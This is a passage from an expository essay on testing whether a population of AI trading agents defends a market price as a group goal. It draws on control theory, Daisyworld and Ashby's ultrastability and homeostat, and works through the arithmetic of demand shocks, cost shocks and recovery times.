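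Even the size of the response is weak evidence about the agents. Powers illustrated this with a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns to follow a bug. The angle of its head matches the angle of the bug because any bird that kept the image centred would have to turn by that amount, but the match looks like a law of bird behaviour. Powers called this a behavioural illusion, and he deliberately produced it by changing how the lever affected the bar. His subjects' lever movements then followed the new relationship, and most subjects noticed nothing. In the market, the sellers supply 18 of every 20 additional units that buyers want, and with a gain of 30 they would supply more than 19. This pattern mostly reflects how buyers respond to price, but an observer might think that the agents were tracking demand, which none of them can see.

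### Springs, marbles and markets

Things without goals can pass this test. If a tray hangs from a spring that stretches 1 centimetre per newton, a load of 20 newtons lowers it by 20 centimetres. If it hangs from ten such springs side by side, the same load lowers it by 2 centimetres. The nine added springs have a gain of 9, the deviation is d/(1 + K), and for a varying load S is −12.5, as in the market. A ball in a bowl behaves the same way, since a given sideways push moves it less when the sides curve more steeply.

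A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, so it is both plastic and persistent, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, and examines a series of conditions that might exclude such cases, most of them readings of a proposal by Nagel. Each condition turns out to have a counterexample. One condition is that at least two independent factors must govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the length of the band while gravity pulls on the weight. A steel pendulum with a magnet underneath meets the stricter condition that there be two independent restoring forces. If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water, because the kidneys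 and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

Nagel's final version required that the balance between pushes and corrections depend on how the system is put together. If someone disconnects Watt's governor from the steam engine, the engine's speed no longer affects the spinning weights. Bedau replies that smashing a bowl likewise stops it from returning a marble to the bottom. He attributes the problem to the attempt to describe goals without any notion of what is good.

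The market does well on most of these conditions. Each of the hundred sellers provides a separate restoring response, and the correction stops if an experimenter disconnects them from the price. If the sellers never communicate, the market fails the coordination requirement, but the system that regulates a mammal's blood fails it too.

Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the marble and the springs more simply, in the first step of their classification. Both are passive, since the energy with which they return comes from the push that displaced them, so they are ruled out before purpose is considered. This works for objects on a table, but it also rules out a soaring bird that circles to stay in rising air. It doesn't exclude the market, because the agents run on their own energy, sense the price, and act on it. Yet the market has a stable price for the same kind of reason that the tray has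 a stable height.

The market has no reference level for the price. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) explains that a thermostat senses the room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the difference into heating. The sellers sense the price and act on it, but nothing in the market compares the price with 50. Each agent compares it with its own costs, and the gain of 9 is a by-product of the agents' search for profit, as the next section explains.

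Powers's formula does not capture this difference, because he defined the reference value as whatever value the variable takes when no disturbance is acting, so the tray and the market both have one. His own experiments suggest a more demanding check. When he asked subjects to hold the bar at another position they chose, they did so as accurately as before, with no change to the apparatus. A spring cannot adopt a new resting length in this way. If a group of sellers moved the price from 50 to 55 and held it there against disturbances, with demand and costs unchanged, the observer would have a reason to look for a reference level inside the group. A group that never moves its price may still have a reference level, but this check would not reveal it.

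### Objections from philosophers

The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 paper almost line by line. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. By this definition, a steady market price in a changing world counts as behaviour even if the agents are doing nothing, for example because everyone has signed long contracts. The observer therefore has to record the offers as well as the price.

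Taylor also complained that Rosenblueth and colleagues had not defined "correlation". He assumed they meant only that two things are mutually related. That is no restriction for a market, where the price is related to demand, to costs and probably to the weather. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes. An observer who tests for a price of 50 may well be doing this, since prices matter to people who buy things. Choosing the variable and bounds before the test reduces this problem, but does not show that the chosen goal belongs to the agents.

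One of Taylor's footnotes matters even more for groups, although he did not intend it as an objection. He restated negative feedback as a case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. He treated this as the same idea as control by the margin of error from a goal, but the market shows that they differ. When the sellers offer more, the price falls, and the lower price discourages them from offering still more. The effects of their behaviour oppose it, and we can describe this without mentioning a goal for the price.

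Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. Their central example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver were a mechanism with sense organs and controls instead of a person.

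The question is a good reply to anyone who says that a group of programs cannot have a goal because it has no mind. If the car swerves whenever the man does, he should get out of its way, no matter who or what is driving. An observer can likewise test the hundred sellers as a single system without first deciding what goes on inside any of them. But the example assumes a car that is plainly being steered. An empty car might also follow a man down a hill if its wheels were stuck in a rut that ran along his path. To tell the difference, the man would have to step off the road. Raising demand by 20 units is not an equivalent test of the sellers, because it moves the price along a path that their ordinary selling would take anyway.

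Taylor held that purposive behaviour depends on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On that view, a population's behaviour is purposive only if the population has desires and beliefs over and above those of its members, and measuring gain could not establish whether it does.

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object. The torpedo steers by signals from a ship that is there, but a cat waiting at an empty mousehole receives no such signals and has no mouse with which to reach a "definite correlation". On the 1943 definition, catching a mouse therefore cannot be the cat's goal.

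Groups of agents can be in the cat's position. Suppose that the sellers keep some of their machines free for a large customer who, according to a false rumour, is about to arrive. The observer can't create a disturbance by changing the size of the customer's order, because there is no order. The observer can instead test for a state, here a certain number of free machines. If outsiders fill some of those machines and the sellers clear others to make up for it, the sellers have opposed the disturbance, even though no customer is coming.

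It is therefore safer to state the goal as a value of an outcome variable than as an object. A mouse at least narrows down what a cat might be after, but nothing in the market singles out 40 free machines, or a price of 50, as the state the sellers are trying to reach. If they are aiming for something they never achieve, such as a price that buyers refuse to pay, a test of the steady price would miss it.

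## Telling a defended outcome from an equilibrium that restores itself

The market did well in the test for negative feedback partly because only demand changed. To find out whether the agents defend the price, an observer has to change the other conditions that affect it. The observer first pushes the price and watches it return, then changes these conditions one at a time and records where the price settles.

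### Pushing the price

If an outsider forces the price up to 60 or down to 40 and then stops, the price returns to 50. Every stable system recovers like this, including the lake and the marble in the bowl, so the recovery is not evidence of a goal.

The push is still useful because it shows how long the price takes to settle, and so how long to wait after each later change. A large push may also reveal a second steady price, such as 80, which the observer would then have to explain as well.

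### Changing demand and costs

Suppose buyers now want 20 more units at every price. The market settles where

570 − p = 50 + 9p, which gives 10p = 520 and p = 52.

Now suppose instead that demand stays as it was and electricity becomes more expensive, so that each unit costs every owner 10 more to supply. A price of 60 then leaves an owner with what a price of 50 did before, so each agent offers at 60 what it used to offer at 50. Its offer is 0.5 + 0.09(p − 10), and the hundred together offer 50 + 9(p − 10), or 9p − 40. The market settles where

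550 − p = 9p − 40, which gives 10p = 590 and p = 59.

If the bounds are 48 and 52, the price looks defended against changes in demand, but it rises and falls almost as much as costs do. We should expect this if the price is a by-product of agents seeking a profit.

The two results are connected. If demand rises by x and costs rise by c, then 550 + x − p = 50 + 9(p − c), so

p = 50 + 0.1x + 0.9c.

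With gain K, a change in demand moves the price by x/(1 + K), as in the feedback test, and a change in costs moves it by cK/(1 + K). If the agents were eleven times as sensitive to price, K would be 99. The same rise in demand would then move the price by only 0.2, but the rise in costs would move it by 9.9. In a market like this, a better score in the feedback test means that the price follows costs more closely.

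Agents who aimed at a price of 50 and had the means would keep it there through both changes. When demand rose, they would sell 520 units. When costs rose, they would still sell 500, even though each agent would now normally offer only 4.1 units at that price and would want 60 for the fifth.

The conditions have to change one at a time because their effects can cancel out. If demand fell by 90 while costs rose by 10, the price would stay at 50, and an observer who did not know about both changes might take this for a strong defence. Costs also have to rise for every agent. If they rose by 10 for just one, the price would move only to 50.09, because that agent supplies about 1 per cent of the total.

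### Daisyworld

A model from the 1980s shows how closely a by-product can resemble a defended outcome. The British scientist James Lovelock had proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), critics objected that this would require foresight or planning by organisms, and Lovelock invented an imaginary planet to show that it would not. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) sets out the model's equations.

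Only black and white daisies grow on this planet. White daisies reflect 75 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground 50 per cent and black daisies 25 per cent, so black patches are warmer than white ones. Both colours grow at a rate that depends on the temperature T where they stand:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)².

The growth rate β is highest at 22.5°C and falls to zero at 5°C and 40°C. New daisies need bare ground, so each colour reproduces at the rate xβ, where x is the bare share of the planet. In each unit of time, 0.3 of the daisies die, so a colour spreads when xβ is above 0.3 and shrinks when it is below.

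When the areas of black and white daisies are both steady, xβ equals 0.3 for each colour. Both colours share the same bare ground, x, so they must have the same growth rate, β. Black patches are warmer, so they must be as far above 22.5°C as white patches are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's numbers, the patches differ by 10 degrees, so black daisies are at 27.5°C and white ones at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is. The growth rate at both temperatures is 0.918, which leaves about a third of the planet bare.

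If the sun brightens, black patches become too hot and white patches come closer to their best temperature. White daisies spread and black ones decline, so the planet reflects more light and cools. Wood and colleagues report that both colours survive while the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. Over that range, by the model's equations, a bare planet would warm from about 6°C to about 52°C. With daisies, the planet's temperature falls from about 26°C to about 20°C, because cool white patches replace warm black ones.

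Watson and Lovelock stress that the system contains "no physically real reference temperature". A daisy's growth depends on the temperature of its own patch and how much bare ground is left, and nothing in the model compares the planet's temperature with a target. Yet an observer who varied only the sunlight would have more reason to attribute a goal to the daisies than to the sellers, because the planet resists a change in conditions that would make most of it uninhabitable.

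To show that the planet's steady temperature is a by-product, the observer has to change the temperature that suits the daisies. If both colours grew best at 32.5°C, their patches would settle at 37.5°C and 27.5°C, and the planet would be about 10 degrees warmer. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* includes a simulation in which growth was fastest at 22.5°C but deaths were fewest at 32.5°C. The planet settled at 32.5°C, so its temperature depended on the daisies' death rate, much as the price of computing time depends on the owners' costs.

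Daisyworld also shows why a test should disturb the system in both directions. Its mechanism is usually called rein control because, as *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) explains, the two colours pull the temperature in opposite directions. A single rein can only pull one way, like the heater in an example from Wood and colleagues, which can keep a room at 22.5°C as long as it is always colder outside but can do nothing about a heatwave. Similarly, sellers with no spare machines can withhold units when demand falls but cannot add any when it rises.

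### What breaks the regulation

Watson and Lovelock tried to break the regulation by making white clouds form over the black daisies, so that both colours cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, because the black ones were warmer and so did better on a cool planet. The black daisies still kept the temperature steady, though below the level at which they grow best. Watson and Lovelock attributed this to the shape of the growth curve. Whichever way the daisies push the temperature, they eventually reach a point where more daisies mean slower growth.

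The daisies die out if sunlight moves outside the range they can survive, and the planet's temperature jumps to that of bare rock. If the sun was too bright, dimming it a little does not bring them back. In a later version on a two-dimensional grid, which Wood and colleagues review, regulation lasted until the sun's brightness reached 1.8 or more, depending on the growth rule, and life did not recover until brightness had fallen to 1.25.

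Regulation also depends on how heat flows. If heat spreads perfectly, black and white patches have the same temperature, so a brighter sun no longer favours one colour. If no heat flows between patches, regulation by the two colours together also collapses. On a grid, regulation fails completely if seeds land anywhere instead of next to their parents. Making randomly chosen sites infertile has little effect until they make up about 41 per cent of the planet and cut the vegetation into separate fragments, after which regulation gradually breaks down. If the daisies instead live in separate squares that keep shrinking, regulation weakens as soon as the squares start to shrink.

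A new species can be the worst disturbance. In 1991, Keeling added a plant he called kudzu, which was as dark as the black daisies but grew best at 33°C. In conditions where black daisies would normally dominate, the kudzu drove them out and heated the planet until the white daisies, and eventually everything else, died. The equivalent for the market would be to add a few agents that follow a different rule, a test that an observer who changed only demand and costs would miss.

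### Was the optimum built in?

Critics said that Daisyworld works only because its inventors gave the daisies the right properties. James Kirchner, an earth scientist at Berkeley, called those properties contrived and implausible, as NZ Skeptics (1991) reported, and said that the planet would lose its stability if more realistic daisies appeared. Richard Dawkins expected cheats, daisies that would save the resources needed to make pigment while still benefiting from the climate that others provided. Lovelock responded by adding faster-growing grey daisies, which made little difference because they flourished only when the temperature was already good.

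A more serious criticism was that the daisies' preferred temperature was the same for both colours and never changed. In *Darwinian Daisyworld*, Robertson and Robinson (1998) let it shift towards the prevailing temperature, and the planet could no longer regulate its temperature. When the sun brightened, the black daisies adapted to the heat instead of being replaced by white ones. They inferred a trade-off between regulating an environment and adapting to it.

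Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that daisies that could adapt without limit could live near absolute zero, and that regulation returned once the temperatures at which life can function well were limited. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) added that adaptation can widen the range of conditions in which life persists. Wood and colleagues remark that organisms able to adapt to anything do not need to regulate their surroundings. Dyke (2009) went further, arguing in his thesis that regulation emerges because of Darwinian evolution rather than in spite of it.

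The replies show that regulation doesn't require a fixed optimum, but they don't show that Daisyworld resembles the Earth. Wood and colleagues concede that the original model is a special case, uncommon in nature, because in it a daisy that warms its own patch also warms the planet. Simulations by Williams and Noble, in which both colour and preferred temperature could evolve, are more useful for a test of goals. When colour evolved fast enough, the planet stayed near one preferred temperature until the sun became too bright, then collapsed and settled near another. The daisies held the temperature steady for long periods, but its value depended on which kind of daisy happened to be living there.

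### Defenders that fail and by-products that pass

In the original market, the price passes for as long as costs stay the same, and Daisyworld passes for as long as the daisies' needs do. If the observer never changes the decisive condition, a by-product looks like a defended outcome. The opposite mistake is to miss a real defence because it is weak. Four populations of sellers, all with a price of 50 to begin with, illustrate both mistakes:

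| Population | Price if demand rises by 20 | Price if costs rise by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent offers what its own costs justify | 52 | 59 |
| The agents sell 500 units and ignore the price | 70 | 50 |
| The agents aim at 50, with a gain of 1 | 60 | 50 |
| The agents aim at 50, with a gain of 99 | 50.2 | 50 |

Only the agents with a gain of 99 keep the price between 48 and 52 both times. The agents with a gain of 1 also aim at 50, since they offer one more unit in total for every 1 that the price rises above it. But a rise in demand moves their price five times as far as it moves the original market's. An observer who accepted only groups that passed the demand test would reject these agents and accept the original market, which has no goal for its price.

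The rise in costs distinguishes the weak defenders from agents who follow their own costs with a gain of 1. Both groups would let the price reach 60 when demand rose, but when costs rose, the cost followers' price would go to 55, while the weak defenders' price would stay at 50. The price would also stay at 50 if agents sold a fixed 500 units, so neither disturbance is enough on its own to identify the weak defenders.

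A slow defender can fail the test if the test is too short. Suppose the sellers check the price once a week and add 0.1 units to their total offer for every 1 that the price is above 50. After demand rises by 20, the price jumps to 70, and the gap then shrinks by a tenth each week. The price is still about 63 after four weeks and does not fall below 52 until week 22. An observer who stopped after a month would record a failure, although these sellers will eventually bring the price all the way back to 50, which the original market never does.

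A short test can also mistake a by-product for a defended outcome. If the owners buy electricity on quarterly contracts, a rise in the market price can take up to three months to reach the agents. Until then, the price of computing time will stay at 50 whether or not anyone is defending it.

Finally, a population may change what it defends. Sellers who had been holding the price at 50 might decide, when costs rose by 10, to hold it at 59, much as a feverish body defends a higher temperature. The price in the original market would also rise to 59, so the observer has to disturb demand again while costs are still high. If demand then rose by 50, sellers with a high gain would keep the price close to 59, but the price in the original market would rise to 64.

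### How large a disturbance should be

A disturbance has to be large enough to push the outcome out of bounds if nobody defends it, but small enough that the population can keep the outcome in bounds if it tries. In the market, an undefended price leaves the range from 48 to 52 if demand changes by more than 20 units or costs change by more than about 2.2.

The upper limit depends on the agents' machines. In the earlier case, the hundred agents could supply at most 520 units, so they could keep the price at 52 or below only if demand rose by no more than 22. Only increases between 20 and 22 units would be useful, which leaves almost no room for error. It would be better to cut demand by 50, since selling less takes no extra machines. The price would fall to 45 without a defence, and defenders could keep it near 50 by selling about 450 units. A cost increase of 10 would also work, because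 holding the price at 50 would still mean selling 500 units.

A population also needs enough different responses to defend an outcome. W. Ross Ashby explained why in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using a game played on a table. One player, representing the disturbances, picks a row. The other, representing the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Ashby considered tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the regulator must change columns to get the same outcome from two different rows. With three columns, it can get the same outcome from at most three rows. At the fourth row it has to reuse a column, which gives a different outcome. With nine rows and three columns, there will be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, however well the regulator plays.

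Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The Cybernetics Society quotes his short version, "only variety can destroy variety". It means that a regulator that has to handle many different disturbances needs many different responses.

Suppose the sellers can offer only 470, 500 or 530 units in total, because their machines come in large blocks. Demand changes by one of nine amounts, from −40 to +40 in steps of 10. If the sellers always offered 500, there would be nine different prices, from 10 to 90. If they choose the best of their three levels each time, the price is always 40, 50 or 60. These are the fewest different prices the law of requisite variety allows, but the price is still outside the bounds for six of the nine changes. For a fair test, the observer could use only changes of −30, 0 and +30, which the sellers can match exactly. If the price then left the bounds, it would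 not be for lack of suitable responses.

The law requires a minimum variety of responses only where each disturbance needs its own response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. A barrier can also reduce the variety of disturbances that get through, without responding to any of them. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell stops most blows, with a fencer, who has to watch each attack and parry it. The year-long contracts in an earlier example kept the price steady the way a shell would.

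Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, applied this reasoning to the real Earth. Human emissions had raised carbon dioxide in the air by about 35 per cent since pre-industrial times, from roughly 275 to 370 parts per million. He argued that if living things tightly regulated the gas, they should have taken up much more of it. But plants and soils had increased their uptake by only about 2 per cent of the carbon that passes through them each year. Kirchner calculated that changes of 3 to 4 per cent in the natural flows between air, land and sea could have prevented the rise, so it is hard to argue that preventing it was too big a task.

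Kirchner also compared uptake on land with uptake by the ocean, which absorbs carbon mainly through chemistry and physics and needs no regulator. The ocean's uptake had also grown by about 2 per cent. If life were regulating the gas, uptake on land should have responded more strongly than the ocean's. A very slow defence might not show up within a few centuries, but Kirchner found no sign of one in the geological record either. Temperature and carbon dioxide have peaked together over at least the past 300 million years, so he argued that if living things do control the gas as part of a thermostat, the thermostat has been working backwards.

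### What a pass rules out

Suppose a market's price stays at 50 both when demand rises by 20 and when costs rise by 10. If each agent were offering what its own costs justify, the price would be 59 after the rise in costs, so the observer can reject that explanation. Other explanations that involve no group goal may still fit.

For example, the trading platform might forbid any price above 50. After the rise in costs, agents who each followed their own costs would offer only 410 units at that price. Buyers would still want 500, so 90 units of demand would go unmet while the price stayed at 50. Agents defending the price would sell all 500. The observer could also cut demand by 50 and see whether the price falls to 45, which a ceiling would not prevent. Either check can tell a ceiling from a defended price, but someone has to think of the ceiling first, and the first two results would not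 suggest it.

A failed test also applies only to the variable tested. Prices of 52 and 59 rule out a strong defence of 50, but not a defence of the owners' margin, because subtracting the added cost from the price gives 52 and 49, both within 2 of 50. To test this, the observer could take ten agents out of the market and leave costs unchanged. If the remaining ninety were not defending the margin, they would offer 45 + 8.1p, and the price would settle at about 55.5. If they were, each would sell about 5.6 units to keep the margin at 50.

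Kirchner warned that people who look for examples that confirm regulation will always find them, because they can reinterpret the theory or the observations until the two match. Someone determined to find a goal in the market could likewise switch from price to margin to some other quantity. The observer can guard against this by reporting which explanation each disturbance has eliminated, for example "the owners' costs do not account for this price". A claim that the group has a goal goes further, because it also rules out explanations that nobody has yet thought to test.

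## Testing for ultrastability

Changing demand or costs shows how agents behave under a given rule, but the rules that AI agents follow can also change. Agents drop strategies that lose money, owners retrain them or replace them with newer models, and operators step in when something looks wrong. A population might hold a price at 50 for months by one method and, when that method stops working, return to 50 by another. A test for ultrastability checks for this kind of recovery.

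### A fast loop and a slow one

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) asks how a kitten learns to behave near a fire. At first it may paw at the fire, stalk it, sniff it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire flares up or dies down. Ashby took the nervous system to be a mechanism, so he had to explain how a mechanism could get from the kitten's behaviour to the cat's without anyone specifying the right behaviour in advance.

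Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables, such as skin temperature and blood sugar, within limits the body can stand. The cat does this by a fast feedback loop between its movements and the warmth of its skin. The kitten has the same loop with the wrong settings. He supposed that these settings are step-functions, quantities that stay constant, jump to a new value and stay constant again. For example, when a strand of elastic is stretched too far and snaps, its pull drops to zero and stays there.

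In an ultrastable system, the settings jump only when an essential variable gets close to its limit. If the new settings lead back to the limit, they jump again, and the system keeps the first settings that don't. The essential variable therefore changes the fast loop's settings through a slow loop. Ashby described the slow loop as "working intermittently and at a much slower order of speed" in the book's second edition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes.

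The jumps have to begin while the animal is still alive, so the value that triggers them must lie between the normal range and the fatal one. A new setting doesn't have to be better than the last, only different. Ashby found the same pattern in the biologist Jennings's account of Stentor, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings directed carmine grains at it, the animal at first did nothing, then bent aside, briefly reversed the current of water that brought the grains, and shrank into its tube. When the grains still came, it broke loose and swam away to build a tube elsewhere.

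Ashby illustrates the difference between the two kinds of regulation with an aeroplane's automatic pilot, which keeps the plane level by rolling it left whenever it rolls right. If a mechanic connects the ailerons, the flaps that roll the plane, the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot makes every small roll larger and never stops doing so. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, its settings would keep changing until the corrections worked.

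### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to check this reasoning. He completed it in March 1948, according to Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre, and these currents turned the other magnets. Controls on each unit set the direction and strength of the incoming currents. With some settings, the four magnets moved to the centre and returned there if pushed. With others, they swung away from it faster and faster.

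Ashby then used stepping switches to change the settings. Each of the four units had one switch with 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He wired the positions with values from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung to about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and that unit's switch moved on one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The machine kept no record of which positions had worked.

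Ashby's simplest homeostat experiment used one unit that fed back into itself. He pushed the magnet and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection by hand, so that the current drove the magnet further in whatever direction it was already going. The magnet swung past its limit and the switch moved to its next position, which happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked.

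With three units in a ring, Ashby could see how the machine compensated for a reversed link. At first, unit 2 moved the same way as unit 1, unit 3 moved the same way as unit 2, and unit 3 pushed unit 1 back. He then reversed the link from 2 to 3, so that unit 3 pushed unit 1 further out. The magnets moved further and further from their starting positions, and the switches started moving. When the machine was stable again, he pushed unit 1 and found that unit 2 now moved the opposite way. The stepping switch that controlled the link from 1 to 2 had reversed it, which made up for the reversal he had made by hand.

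He also tried complications he had not thought of when he designed the machine. When he tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, the machine became unstable, then changed to settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. A population of agents can come to depend on a restriction in the same way. If the sellers' rules have developed under a price ceiling, removing the ceiling may upset a market that has been steady for months.

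### Reversing a connection in the market

An observer can reverse the market's feedback, as the mechanic did with the plane's. Suppose the hundred sellers learn the price from a number s on the platform's screen, and the platform starts to show 100 − p instead of p. At a price of 50, the screen still shows 50 and nothing changes. But if the price rises to 51, the sellers see 49 and offer fewer units. Their gain is now −9 instead of 9, so the price keeps rising until they offer nothing for sale.

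Agents with a fixed rule behave like the automatic pilot. If the population is ultrastable with respect to the price, its members start to change their rules when the price leaves its limits, and stop when they reach rules that work. For example, each agent might offer 9.5 − 0.09s units. Since s is 100 − p,

9.5 − 0.09(100 − p) = 0.5 + 0.09p,

which is the offer that each agent used to make at the true price.

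The observer can detect the change without access to the agents' programs, because offers used to rise with the number on the screen and now fall as it rises. Ashby justified this kind of inference with the example of a drug that slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Because the results were consistent within each day, something that affects the heart must have stayed constant through the first day, changed overnight and then stayed constant at its new value.

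If the population does not recover, it may still have a slow loop, because the value that triggers a change may lie far outside the bounds the observer chose. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, so injury did not prompt her to change what she was doing. Her mother several times found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. Similarly, sellers who change their rules only when the price passes 80 would not react to a disturbance that takes it to 55.

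Agents may also change rules too often. Each trial has to last long enough to show whether the rule works. If the price takes a day to settle, agents who switch every hour will abandon good rules before they have had any effect. An ultrastable system also gets no warning of a sudden drop. Ashby imagined a homeostat attached to a powerful spring that would be released at one particular position of the magnets. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because everything would be within limits until it got there.

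Repeating the experiment on the same population can spoil the results. When Ashby reversed one switch from time to time, the homeostat soon reached settings that were stable with the switch in either position, and then stopped changing them. Sellers who meet the reversed screen every few weeks may likewise arrive at a rule that works with both screens, such as always offering 5 units. An observer testing them later would see a fixed rule and no sign of the search that produced it. Running each test on a fresh copy of the population avoids this.

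### What sets off the change

A reversal experiment can show that a population has a slow loop, but not which variable drives it. A runaway price takes the outcome out of bounds, but it also ruins the agents' earnings, since they end up selling nothing, and anyone watching the market will notice it. Any of these could make the agents change their rules. If the price itself does, there is some reason to say the population is defending the price. If each agent changes because it is losing money, or because its owner replaces agents that lose money, the price may recover only as a by-product. If an operator resets the agents whenever the price looks wrong, the slow loop includes a person.

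A system can change itself and recover an outcome even when that outcome plays no part in triggering the change. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), a lecture on Ashby's ideas, describes robots that steered towards a light under the control of artificial neurons. A neuron's connections could change when its activity became too high or too low. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots that approached the light while keeping their neurons' activity within its normal range. He then swapped each robot's left and right light sensors. The robot became unstable, its connections began to change, and it eventually approached the light again. The robot had no measure of whether it was getting closer to the light. Its connections responded only to the activity of individual neurons, but evolution had favoured robots in which normal activity and approaching the light occurred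 together.

Large networks can work like this too. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks* (2014) applies Ashby's idea to the Internet, with congestion as the condition the system must escape. A computer sending data usually slows its transmission when some of that data goes missing, without measuring congestion across the whole network.

To find out which variable matters in the market, the observer needs disturbances that change one of them and leave the others within limits. The agents' earnings follow from their rule. Since an agent sells every unit that costs its owner less than the price, its earnings after running costs are 0.5p + 0.045p², which comes to 137.5 at a price of 50. Suppose an agent gives up its strategy if it earns less than 100, and the price limits are 48 and 52. Three disturbances then have these effects before anyone changes a rule:

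| Disturbance | Price | Each agent's earnings | Price the operator sees | A change of rules points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want 50 more units | 55 | 163.6 | 55 | the price or the operator |
| Every agent pays a flat fee of 50 | 50 | 87.5 | 50 | the agents' earnings |
| The operator's display shows 55 in error | 50 | 137.5 | 55 | the operator |

The flat fee makes the agents poorer without changing the price. Each agent pays the same amount however much it sells, so the same units remain worth selling. If the agents change their rules after the rise in demand but not after the fee or the false display, the price itself probably caused the change.

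If some agents earn a bonus when the price stays near 50, a rise in demand would cut their earnings, and they would react as though they were watching the price. The experimenter should therefore pay the bonus throughout the test, whatever the price does. Other agents may change strategy whenever they think they could earn more, even if they are already doing well. They would also change when demand rose, but might not stop when the price was back between 48 and 52, so the observer has to record where the changes stop as well as when they start.

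If the operator is the cause, the sellers alone are not ultrastable, although the sellers and the operator together may be. Ashby made the same point about training animals. An experimenter who gives rewards and punishments by fixed rules is part of the experiment's machinery, and an apparatus could do the same job.

### How long recovery takes

The time a population takes to recover is also evidence about the cause. Suppose the sellers form three subgroups, each running a different program, and the reversed screen has made all three sets of rules useless. Each new strategy a subgroup tries has a 0.2 probability of working, whatever the other subgroups are doing. The price recovers only when all three have a working strategy.

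If the agents can see only the common outcome, they cannot tell which subgroup is at fault, so all three subgroups try something new while the price is wrong. They must all succeed in the same round, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so recovery takes 1/0.008 = 125 rounds on average.

Now suppose that each subgroup can tell whether its own strategy works, and keeps it if it does. The probability that a given subgroup is still searching after t rounds is 0.8ᵗ, so all three have finished with probability (1 − 0.8ᵗ)³. The average recovery time is the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that at least one subgroup is still searching:

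Σ [1 − (1 − 0.8ᵗ)³] = 3/0.2 − 3/0.36 + 1/0.488 ≈ 8.7 rounds.

If the subgroups had to search one after another, each starting when the one before had finished, the average would be 3/0.2 = 15 rounds. The gap widens quickly as the number of subgroups goes up:

| Subgroups | All redraw until the price is right | One after another | Each keeps what works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 rounds | 15 rounds | 8.7 rounds |
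| 5 | 3,125 rounds | 25 rounds | 10.7 rounds |
| 10 | 9,765,625 rounds | 50 rounds | 13.6 rounds |

Ashby compared three ways for a system of 1,000 variables to become stable, where each variable has a one-in-two chance of succeeding in any second. If all of them had to succeed at once, the wait would be about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they succeeded one after another, they would need 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. Ashby gave 8 minutes because he multiplied by a half where his formula divides by it. If they proceeded independently, he roughly estimated half a second, but waiting for the slowest variable would take about 11 seconds. These corrections don't affect his conclusion that an event that is impossible in practice when its parts must happen together can be easy when they can happen separately.

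An observer could use recovery time to judge whether the three subgroups search separately or redraw together. If each subgroup keeps what works, the price recovers within 10 rounds 71 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if all redraw together. A price that is still wrong after 30 rounds almost rules out separate searching, which takes that long less than once in 200 times. Joint redrawing takes longer than 30 rounds in 79 per cent of cases, and an observer would have to wait 373 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a group recover.

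These calculations need an estimate of the 0.2, which the observer can get by putting one subgroup in a copy of the market where the others already have strategies that work. They also assume blind search. If the agents can work out from a few trades that the screen is showing the wrong number, they may all change to the right rule on the first try, and then the observer can't tell from the recovery time what they were responding to.

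If the agents search blindly, a quick recovery by a large population suggests that each member was reacting to something of its own, which weakens the case that the group was acting on the price. It doesn't rule out that the group was doing so, because the parts of a single animal can also learn separately. Ashby quotes an experiment in which Parker fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side took only the meat. When Parker moved to the other side, it accepted the paper and had to learn the difference separately.

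### Why large groups are harder to stabilise

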